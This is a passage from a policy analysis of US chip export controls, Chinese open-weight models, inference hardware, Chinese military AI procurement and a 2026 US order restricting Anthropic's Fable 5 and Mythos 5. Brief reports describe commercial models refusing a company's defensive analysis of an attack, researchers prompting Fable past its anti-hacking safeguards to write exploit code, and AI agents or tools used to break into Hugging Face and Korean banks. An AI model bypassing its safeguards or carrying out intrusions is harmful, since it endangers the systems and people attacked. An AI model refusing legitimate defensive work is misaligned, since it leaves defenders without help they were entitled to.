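Chip controls can make the adversary wait even longer if they also slow the foreign laboratories whose weights the adversary would have downloaded. But as Commey writes, they "cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights that are already trained".

The model also calculates the probability that selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. With Commey's example values, defenders need five months on average. They succeed about 70 percent of the time with a one-year head start, but only 9 percent of the time with two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay. Z.ai said it wanted the time for its own safeguards, so these results don't show whether its decision was right, but they suggest that such short delays help defenders little.

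Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and publishing with few safeguards in 7 percent. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control rose to 32 percent, almost level with publishing with safeguards. The assumed values are illustrative, not measured, so the percentages don't show how likely each policy is to be best in reality.

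At least one defender has needed an open model. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing models. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused to handle real attack commands. It finished the work with its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Who trains the next one?

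Defenders of the controls can accept all this and reply that a published model improves only when a laboratory with enough compute trains it further. Anyone could download K3 in July, for example, but turning it into K3.1 Pro took much more reinforcement learning, and most people who had K3 waited for Moonshot to do it. Moonshot expects the time between its releases to double if it loses its overseas compute, and everyone who relies on its weights would then wait longer too.

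This reply is right about future models but much less reassuring about the dangerous skills of existing ones. For example, a hospital system with an unpatched flaw is no safer if the model that found the flaw is six months old.

Laboratories may also stop publishing model weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Meta's 2026 model, Muse Spark, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through their developers' own services. A laboratory that publishes its weights pays for the training, while other companies can sell the use of its model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

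Other developments favour open weights. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it. A chip shortage may even encourage publication, because a laboratory that can't serve the whole world from its own data centres can still win users by letting them run the model on their own hardware.

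If Chinese laboratories did stop publishing model weights, Chinese customers could still use the best models through their developers' services. But each answer would depend on chips the developer controls, and other countries, smaller companies and American researchers would no longer get copies of new models. Hardware controls would then affect deployed AI more than they do now.

### The limit Moonshot set for itself

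A laboratory can also deliberately weaken a model in one area before publishing it. As fears grew that AI could make hacking far easier, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026), compared with 33 percent for K3.

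Chip rules played no part in that 9.5-point drop. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.5 points on K3, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that outsiders couldn't check the numbers until the weights came out.

AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that it did about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June. K3.1 Pro was the first open model to do that well, even though its training had been cut back. The paper also found that open models' lag in hacking ability had stayed at roughly its July level.

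In the summer, Z.ai had done nearly the opposite, adding training data and exercises that made GLM-5.3 better at finding security flaws. It then delayed releasing the weights because it was worried about the result. Both companies are Chinese and face the same chip controls, so the controls can't explain why one trained for this skill and the other trained some of it away.

The effect of Moonshot's choice to leave material out of K3's training may not last either. It should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse requests, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can train K3 further on the missing material, using far less compute than it took to build the model.

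## The H20, the H200 and the chips needed to run models

Downloading Kimi K3 costs almost nothing, but generating each answer takes time on an accelerator. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so K3, with 104 billion active parameters, does roughly 200 billion operations per token. Chips therefore limit how much AI a country can use, even if it gets all its models free. The limit gets tighter as people turn to reasoning models and agents, which use far more tokens per request.

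### Why memory sets the speed

A model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the active weights from memory for each one. The weights of an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fill 35 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs about 10 milliseconds to read them and can write at most 96 tokens a second for one user. The arithmetic for each token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor spends over 99 percent of its time waiting for data.

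Companies reduce this waste by batching, which means reading the weights once to compute the next token for many users. With this model, an H100 could serve about 150 users at a time before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. But the chip must also read the keys and values stored for each user's conversation, so long texts still use a lot of memory bandwidth, however many users share the weights.

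TPP, the main measure in the US rules, counts only arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with this in mind, and cut its arithmetic to about 15 percent of the H100's while giving it faster memory:

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,800 | 3.35 terabytes a second |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,400 | 4.0 terabytes a second |
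| H200 | 989 trillion | 15,800 | 4.8 terabytes a second |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 trillion | 20,800 | 6.0 terabytes a second |

The figures for the H200 and AMD's chip are from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

An H20 could generate up to 114 tokens a second for a single user of the 35-billion-parameter model, 19 percent more than an H100. This is close to a SemiAnalysis estimate, cited by IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank), that the H20 is about 20 percent faster at inference. The H20 loses this advantage with large batches because it reaches the limit of its computing power at about 18 users. For 100 people having short chats, the H100 would generate more than four times as many tokens. The H20 works best with long texts and small batches.

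### The H20 ban and its reversal

By early 2025 Chinese companies had about a million H20s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered another $16 billion worth, which IFP calculated as about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. IFP urged BIS to stop the shipments, arguing that developers now used inference to build models as well as to run them, notably in reinforcement learning.

IFP also found a legal reason to stop them. US rules already barred the export of many ordinary chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer, defined by its computing speed and the space it takes up. About 2,700 H20s in one data centre would count as one. The three buyers would have had to split their order among some 500 separate clusters to stay under the limit, which nobody building an AI data centre would normally do.

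In April 2025, shortly after IFP published this, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had restricted H20 exports over concerns about the chips' use in supercomputers. The ban lasted about three months. In July the Trump administration signalled that it might allow the sales again as part of its trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

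By then the Chinese orders had largely disappeared. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, the company sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025 and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition. Beijing was also discouraging purchases of other Nvidia products. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

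The 6000D shows that Washington had started to limit memory bandwidth as well as computing speed. The chip's memory bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under an export limit of 1,400, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about a third of the H20's bandwidth, and Chinese buyers could get a cheaper and faster gaming card on the grey market.

### Permission to buy the H200

In December 2025, eight months after Washington banned sales of the H20 to China, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States got a 25 percent share. The H200 can do over six times as much arithmetic per second as the H20 and has 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

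The January 2026 rule set the bandwidth limit for case-by-case review at 6,500 gigabytes a second, high enough for both the H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS also requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. The Chinese buyer has to screen the people who use its chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan cross the Pacific twice on their way to China. The US government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States.

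Very few completed the journey:

| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders reported in January 2026 | About 2 million |
| Most that the BIS rule might allow, by IFP's estimate | 1 million |
| US approvals in May, about ten companies at 75,000 each | 750,000 |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong in November | 600,000 |
| Beijing's conditional approvals in January | Over 400,000 |
| Beijing's possible approvals, reported in July | Under 200,000 |
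| In mainland China by November, by Grunewald's estimate | 40,000 |

Beijing was responsible for much of the shortfall. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Chinese customs blocked the chips in January. Two weeks later Beijing conditionally cleared purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Smaller companies were meanwhile being drawn towards Chinese chips, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. In May US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Chinese government had not let its companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry. Lutnick had a policy to defend, but the reports from the Chinese side match his account.

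The US government also caused some of the delay. MERICS mentions additional US security reviews, and no chips had shipped when the Commerce Department approved the ten companies in May.

By autumn several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is less certain, because it comes from two anonymous people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those sales had included 600,000 chips, each would have cost at most $4,000, far below any plausible price. At $35,000 each, roughly the unofficial Chinese price a year earlier, $2.4 billion would have bought about 70,000. Either the stockpile is much smaller than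 the two sources believe, or most of it does not appear in that quarter's sales.

Grunewald's figure of 40,000 chips is also an estimate, but it is consistent with a few companies getting 10,000 each. It doesn't include chips in Hong Kong that mainland engineers might use remotely, an arrangement that The Next Web says Chinese regulators have allowed.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

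### How many people 10,000 chips can serve

Whether 10,000 chips is a lot depends on what people do with them. In *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek reported that in one day it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to read 608 billion tokens and write 168 billion, or about 93 million written tokens per chip. At this rate, 10,000 chips would write about 930 billion tokens a day.

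Suppose one person asks a chatbot ten questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens, while another has an agent that writes 50 tokens a second for just under three hours:

| Use | Tokens per person per day | People served by 10,000 chips | Chips needed for 700 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5,000 | 185 million | 38,000 |
| Agent | 500,000 | 1.85 million | 3.8 million |

A chatbot like this could serve all of China's roughly 700 million generative AI users on 38,000 chips, or about 1 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. Giving each of those users an agent would take more chips than China has.

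In practice, the chips would serve fewer people than the table shows. Demand varies over the day, so companies need spare chips for busy hours. Agents also reread long files and conversations, and the table includes little of the computing this takes. K3 uses 2.8 times as many active parameters as the DeepSeek models, so the same chips would serve perhaps a third as many people. Newer chips and better software would raise the number served.

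Even so, a hundredfold difference in use matters more than any of these corrections. A shortage of chips probably can't keep simple chatbots from most of the Chinese population, but it can limit the use of agents, which are the products companies are most willing to pay for. Critics of the controls who say that a country benefits from AI by using it widely are right about chatbots but perhaps wrong about agents.

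### Signs of a shortage

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July 2026, three days after it released K3. The company said that demand had nearly reached its capacity and that "our GPUs are feeling it" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

The Chinese version of the notice was more explicit. 杨 (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*, reproduces the full text, which has "compute shortage" in its title. Moonshot said requests had far exceeded its forecasts and that it would devote all its existing compute to current subscribers. It also planned to sell its coding service separately from its other products so that it could match subscriptions more closely to its compute.

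Z.ai had a similar problem after it released GLM-4.7 in December 2025. According to Asia Society, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it limited new registrations for its coding product to 20 percent of the previous daily number. The commentary also describes frequent service failures at DeepSeek but gives no figures, so it's hard to tell whether DeepSeek fails more often than American services do. DeepSeek's admission that it lacked the high-end compute to offer V4-Pro cheaply is better evidence of a compute shortage.

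Chinese executives have complained about chips for years. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by IFP. Liang had some reason to exaggerate, because DeepSeek wanted more chips.

### Is it the chips?

Sudden demand could explain a lot of this. *Chinese Startup Moonshot's Kimi K3 AI Model Halts New Subscription* (2026) quotes a comment that new releases generally trigger surges, and a company that bought enough chips for its busiest week would leave many of them idle for the rest of the year. Moonshot's pause came within days of a very popular launch, so on its own it is weak evidence about export controls. The stronger evidence is that Z.ai had to ration the same kind of product seven months earlier, and that Moonshot responded by changing what it sells.

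The other obvious explanation for the shortage of chips is a lack of money. Liang's remark may not apply to other start-ups, since DeepSeek grew out of a successful hedge fund. Moonshot and Z.ai have much less to spend than their American rivals and might have too few chips even in a free market. But lack of money can't explain why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which are very rich, want far more Nvidia chips than they can get.

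Prices are the best evidence that chips themselves are scarce. By the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million. If companies simply lacked money, they could not have bid prices up this far. But one person's figure is weak evidence, and AI chips have been in short supply everywhere. Comparing Chinese prices with prices elsewhere would isolate the effect of the controls, and Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price suggests that the effect is substantial.

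Beijing caused some of the shortage in 2026. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist, letting them into the mainland would add about a fifth to all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Washington's controls still explain why China can't buy anything better than an H200 or make enough of its own chips, but Beijing restricted the H200 itself more tightly than Washington did.

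### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia and the Trump administration argue that selling these chips keeps China dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for CUDA, and moving it to Huawei's system takes a lot of work. If Chinese laboratories can buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets less revenue and less help improving its software, and Washington can threaten to stop the sales.

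Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In an April 2026 interview, Jensen Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

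Beijing seems to find this argument plausible, since it has kept out chips that Chinese companies badly want. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from Georgetown University's ETO, describes a debate in Chinese official media and policy commentary over whether to buy H200s for faster progress or refuse them to protect domestic suppliers. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, called the January approvals "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the country's leading AI companies still needed Nvidia to keep up.

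But the same behaviour is a serious problem for the policy, because sales can create dependence only if China allows them, and it does so only where it has no good alternative. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. China would then use American chips for training, which its own chips do worst, while Huawei kept its customers for inference.

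Opponents argue that the sales supply what China lacks most. China couldn't have made these chips itself, and any H200s that Chinese companies use at home would free Huawei's chips for export. If those companies can serve customers worldwide without the best chips, as Asia Society argues, the H200's age hardly matters.

Estimates differ on how much computing power the sales would add. In March, IFP (2026) estimated that one million H200s would provide about four times as much as all the AI chips China could make that year. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production alone, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is much higher than IFP's figure implies for all of China. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so by Epoch AI's estimate the sales would only about match Huawei's output, which would still be a very large addition.

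The dispute depends on whether an H200 replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. At present it mostly adds to the supply, because a memory shortage limits Huawei's production and Chinese companies want more chips than it can make. Nvidia could sell hundreds of thousands of H200s without leaving Huawei's chips unsold. The dependence argument would be stronger if Huawei could meet demand, because Nvidia would then be taking sales from it.

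Almost everybody in this debate has something to gain. Huang, who lobbied for months for the H200 decision, has estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia. The US government decides on the licences and takes a quarter of the value of each sale. Anthropic supports strict controls and competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips. American cloud companies would get more of Nvidia's limited production if China got less. Huawei benefits when either government blocks a sale. IFP doesn't sell chips or models, but it has campaigned for tighter controls since before the H20 ban.

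The next test may be Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a much weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is twice the number of AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Nvidia still has to deliver the cards, and Beijing has to let them in, which it refused to do with the RTX Pro 6000D.

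## Military AI on small and uncontrolled chips

ByteDance and Alibaba want hundreds of thousands of chips to serve hundreds of millions of people, but the US government justified its chip controls by citing what China's military might do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) links advanced chips to China's goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". The controls can hinder that goal only where military AI needs the chips they cover. A drone may need one small module and a headquarters may need a single server, while a laboratory that trains its own models may need thousands of accelerators.

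### Modules in drones and missiles

A drone that finds its target by camera runs a small neural network on board. Engineers train the network beforehand and load it onto the drone, so the drone's processor only has to analyse video quickly without using much power. Makers of robots and security cameras need the same kind of processor, and several companies sell compact modules for this, including Nvidia with its Jetson line.

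Ukrainian investigators have found Jetsons in several Russian weapons. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) records one in a Russian variant of an Iranian-designed attack drone. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports another in the V2U, an attack drone that probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. Jamming satellite signals doesn't stop a drone that can navigate this way. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a Jetson that lets the Lancet-3 seek and track objects. In August 2026 Ukraine reported one in a new cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*).

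In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) counts nine records of Nvidia components, across seven types of weapon, in Ukraine's public database of foreign weapon parts as of mid-November. Each record describes a part rather than every drone that carries it, so the count isn't the number of weapons containing Nvidia components.

Ukraine has an interest in publicising these finds, but it publishes photographs of the parts, and hardware from a wreck is much better evidence than a plan or a patent. The hardware still doesn't prove what software the weapon ran or how well it worked. The intelligence agency wrote only that the missile's module "may indicate" the use of AI.

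### Why the chip rules miss them

The Jetson in the MS001 performs 67 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer*. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 536, far below the limits in the October 2023 rule:

| Chip or limit | TPP |
|---|---|
| Jetson module in the MS001 | 536 |
| Lowest limit, only for chips with high performance density | 1,600 |
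| Limit for chips of any density | 4,800 |
| H100 | 15,800 |

The module's official TPP may be only half as high, because advertised speeds for such products often include the speedup from skipping zeros, which BIS doesn't count.

BIS could lower the limits, but many new laptops contain AI processors about as fast as the Jetson module. A rule that covered the Jetson would also cover those laptops, and customs officers, who already struggle to find smuggled servers, would have to look for smuggled laptops too.

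The equipment controls don't help much here either. The defect rate in Epoch AI's illustration would ruin most large dies, but about 77 percent of 100-square-millimetre dies would still work. SMIC should therefore be able to make small drone processors in large numbers without EUV.

Other sanctions on Russia depend on the destination and the type of goods rather than on chip speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority List* (2024), drawn up with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, lists by customs code the 50 kinds of goods that matter most to Russian weapons. In June 2024 the bureau added 522 more codes to the goods that need a licence for Russia or Belarus. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022.

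Smugglers get round this by relabelling modules as consumer gadgets and sending small parcels through shell companies in places like Hong Kong and Turkey. TechSpot cites an American estimate that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia this way in 2023. That amount would buy about 34,000 modules at $500 each.

The rules for exporting these products to China are much looser. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Jetson ECCN codes* puts an older Jetson in export category 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products with encryption. Chinese companies can generally buy such goods without a licence unless they are on the Entity List or are buying for the military.

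Even the strong form of the gate-without-fence hypothesis is right for recognition and guidance on board a weapon. The AI chip controls don't cover the hardware used for these tasks, and although sanctions on Russia do cover it, they have not kept it out of Russian weapons.

### Language models on closed networks

Armies also want language models to translate, summarise intelligence and help staff officers plan. They can't send secrets to a company's website, so they need a model that runs on their own servers. They can get one by downloading published weights.

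Chinese military buyers have openly sought AI models to run on their own networks. In May the military asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises a report by two US House committees. In other notices, buyers asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, servers for a command system that could run Qwen and DeepSeek, and a model to help write medical records.

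Military AI can run on modest hardware. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes Tianji, a military language model from the Chinese company DataExa. The 130-billion-parameter version apparently runs on six Huawei Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. This is plausible because the weights would take up 260 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the six chips have 384 gigabytes in total. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, so a thousand such systems would need less than half a percent of them.

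Reuters found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies in 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and found that several defence companies had won contracts for military AI tools. Recorded Future (2025) describes military patent applications for using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence reports.

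The widest survey comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests included systems to combine data from many sensors, predict political events, track ships and submarines, and suggest decisions to commanders. One system was to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think decision aids appeal to China's military partly because its leaders don't trust the judgement of its officers.

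Tenders and patents don't prove that soldiers use the technology they describe. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 tender for robot dogs that scout in packs. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Probasco and colleagues can't tell whether the requests led to working systems. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments.

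Counting tenders can also overstate the number of projects. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET's McFaul and Bresnick, describes a March 2025 notice for a cyber training ground where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a 10 July notice, also for a cyber training ground, that uses the same two phrases. The two notices could be stages of one project.

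But public tenders leave out classified work, so they could also miss the most important systems. The Chinese military appears to be trying out open-weight models widely, and a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop it from running them.

### Requests for Nvidia's chips

Chinese military buyers keep asking for Nvidia's chips, which is odd if local models need so little hardware and Huawei can supply it. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, examined 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The records include 540 requests by military units and academies for specific chips, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

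*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) describes a network of 374 companies. Some sellers disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers. Costello said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. That claim is too strong, because the records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips but not that they delivered them, as The New York Times notes in *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

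There is better evidence for one university that does research on military aircraft and missiles. Northwestern Polytechnical University has been on the Entity List since 2001, yet its own website records the purchase of two H200s in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story, also lists computing it rented from Chinese suppliers. The known quantities are small:

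| Buyer | Date | Hardware | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military cyber unit | January 2024 | Four servers with A100s, requested | Must support a password-cracking tool |
| Military laboratory | May 2025 | 16 H100s, requested | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | January 2026 | Servers with eight H200s each, rented under two contracts | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
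| Northwestern Polytechnical | April 2026 | At least 24 A100s, rented | Structural and fluid simulations |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | October 2026 | Two H200s, bought | For its management school |

The military laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models' weights take up 204 gigabytes and fit on three H100s. The other 13 may have been for further training or running many copies.

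Renting was easy and cheap. The university paid about 441,000 yuan ($67,000) for each seven-month H200 contract. If a contract covered one server running day and night, each chip cost about $1.64 an hour. That is less than a quarter of the hourly rental price of a newer B300 on the international market in November. The November rule on remote access doesn't apply to these servers because they are already in China.

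Orders this small are very hard to police. C4ADS (2026) found that sellers often hide restricted chips inside large orders for many other products. The controls still caused the military some trouble. After 2022, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, part of China's Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases and had to advertise them again in another form. Military buyers accepted lower specifications and turned to intermediaries, and Costello estimates they took about a year to adapt.

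### Simulation, cyber operations and training

Supporters of the controls can concede all of this and still argue that the most important military uses will need a lot of compute. Bresnick (2026) makes this case in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, a personal commentary published by Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He accepts that computer vision often doesn't need advanced chips. But he argues that combining data from many sensors, training and running language models, and supporting commanders' decisions all need them, so a shortage may keep China from using AI across its whole military.

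The argument is convincing for training, because a military that wanted its own leading model would need a cluster as large as a leading laboratory's. The argument is less convincing for running models, where "advanced compute" can mean anything from Tianji's six chips to a data centre. The known orders are not large enough to suggest that Chinese units are running anything very large, although the biggest projects are probably secret.

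Simulations also vary widely in how much computing power they need. Researchers use them to study airflow, explosions and war games, and larger computers allow finer detail and more trials. WireScreen's records include requests from units that simulate nuclear explosions. But the older nuclear powers designed their warheads on computers far weaker than one H100, so a chip shortage would probably limit improvements rather than the basic capability. Existing restrictions also don't fully stop supercomputing centres from getting AI hardware. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports a recent example.

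Cyber operations may be the hardest case for supporters of the controls. An agent that searches for flaws can use as much compute as its owner can afford, and a state that can run 10,000 agents should find more flaws than one that can run 100. Yet a single attack can require little compute. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP (2026) describes how an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No army has been identified in the case, but an army could use the same tool.

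McFaul and Bresnick offer a better argument for the controls, which doesn't depend on how many chips the military has. As far as they know, commercial laboratories build China's best models and the military adopts them, so if the controls delay DeepSeek or Moonshot, they also delay the military's next model.

### First in the queue

The opposing argument is that armed forces need relatively few chips and can take them before anyone else does, so a national shortage would affect consumers, students and start-ups instead. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Nvidia has an interest in making this claim because it wants to sell to China, and "millions" is generous, since Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at about 2.3 million chips for 2025 and 2026 combined. But a rough calculation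 supports the general point.

Suppose China gave each of its roughly 2 million troops an AI agent that generated half a million tokens a day. At the rate DeepSeek reported for its own service, running these agents would take about 11,000 H800s, or 0.4 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China has. If strict enforcement halved the national total, the share would rise to 0.8 percent. Tripling the number of chips to allow for busy hours and larger models would still leave the share below 3 percent.

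So the controls can't plausibly keep China's military from running the models it already has. They could only do so if military demand grew to a large share of the national supply of computing power, for example if thousands of agents ran continuously on cyberattacks or war games.

It is less certain that the military gets chips before other buyers. The Chinese government can surely order a company to hand over chips in an emergency, but in the public records military buyers look more like ordinary customers. They advertise, accept substitutes and rent from little-known suppliers. One institute advertised the same purchase twice, which it shouldn't have had to do if it had priority. Priority for Huawei's chips also doesn't help a unit whose software needs Nvidia's. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security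 Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that the military was still trying to get Nvidia's best chips because Chinese ones trail them.

Priority access to chips also can't give the military a model that nobody in China has trained. Taking chips from civilian laboratories would make this worse, because the laboratories would take longer to build the models that the military wants next. The shortage therefore affects the armed forces mainly by delaying the models they can use. Under the earlier central estimate, a 6-fold gap in compute accounts for about six months of that delay.

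The delay matters most for finding software flaws, where the side with the better model can patch its own systems and attack the other's first. Even there, the military can download any American open-weight model, so the delay that matters is how far it trails American companies' closed models.

Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". The value of that time depends on how quickly the American military adopts AI, since an army that takes two years to approve a new model could easily waste a six-month lead. Probasco and colleagues warn that the lead of American companies doesn't guarantee that the American military will adopt AI faster than China's.

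## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

The best American models run on servers in their developers' or partners' data centres, so the US government can also restrict access to the models themselves. It tried this in June 2026 with two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order acted on deployed capability more directly than any earlier measure, but most of the people it affected were outside China.

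### From 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking requests, while a few trusted partners got Mythos, with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

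On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

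The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often sends such letters about chip exports to China but had never sent one this broad. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

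The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, which is a questionable basis for barring Canadians. The order also treated use of a model over a network as an export, although BIS had long said that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

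The order applied by nationality, not location, so it barred a French tourist in New York but not an American in Paris. Anthropic couldn't tell these customers apart by internet address, which shows only roughly where someone is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

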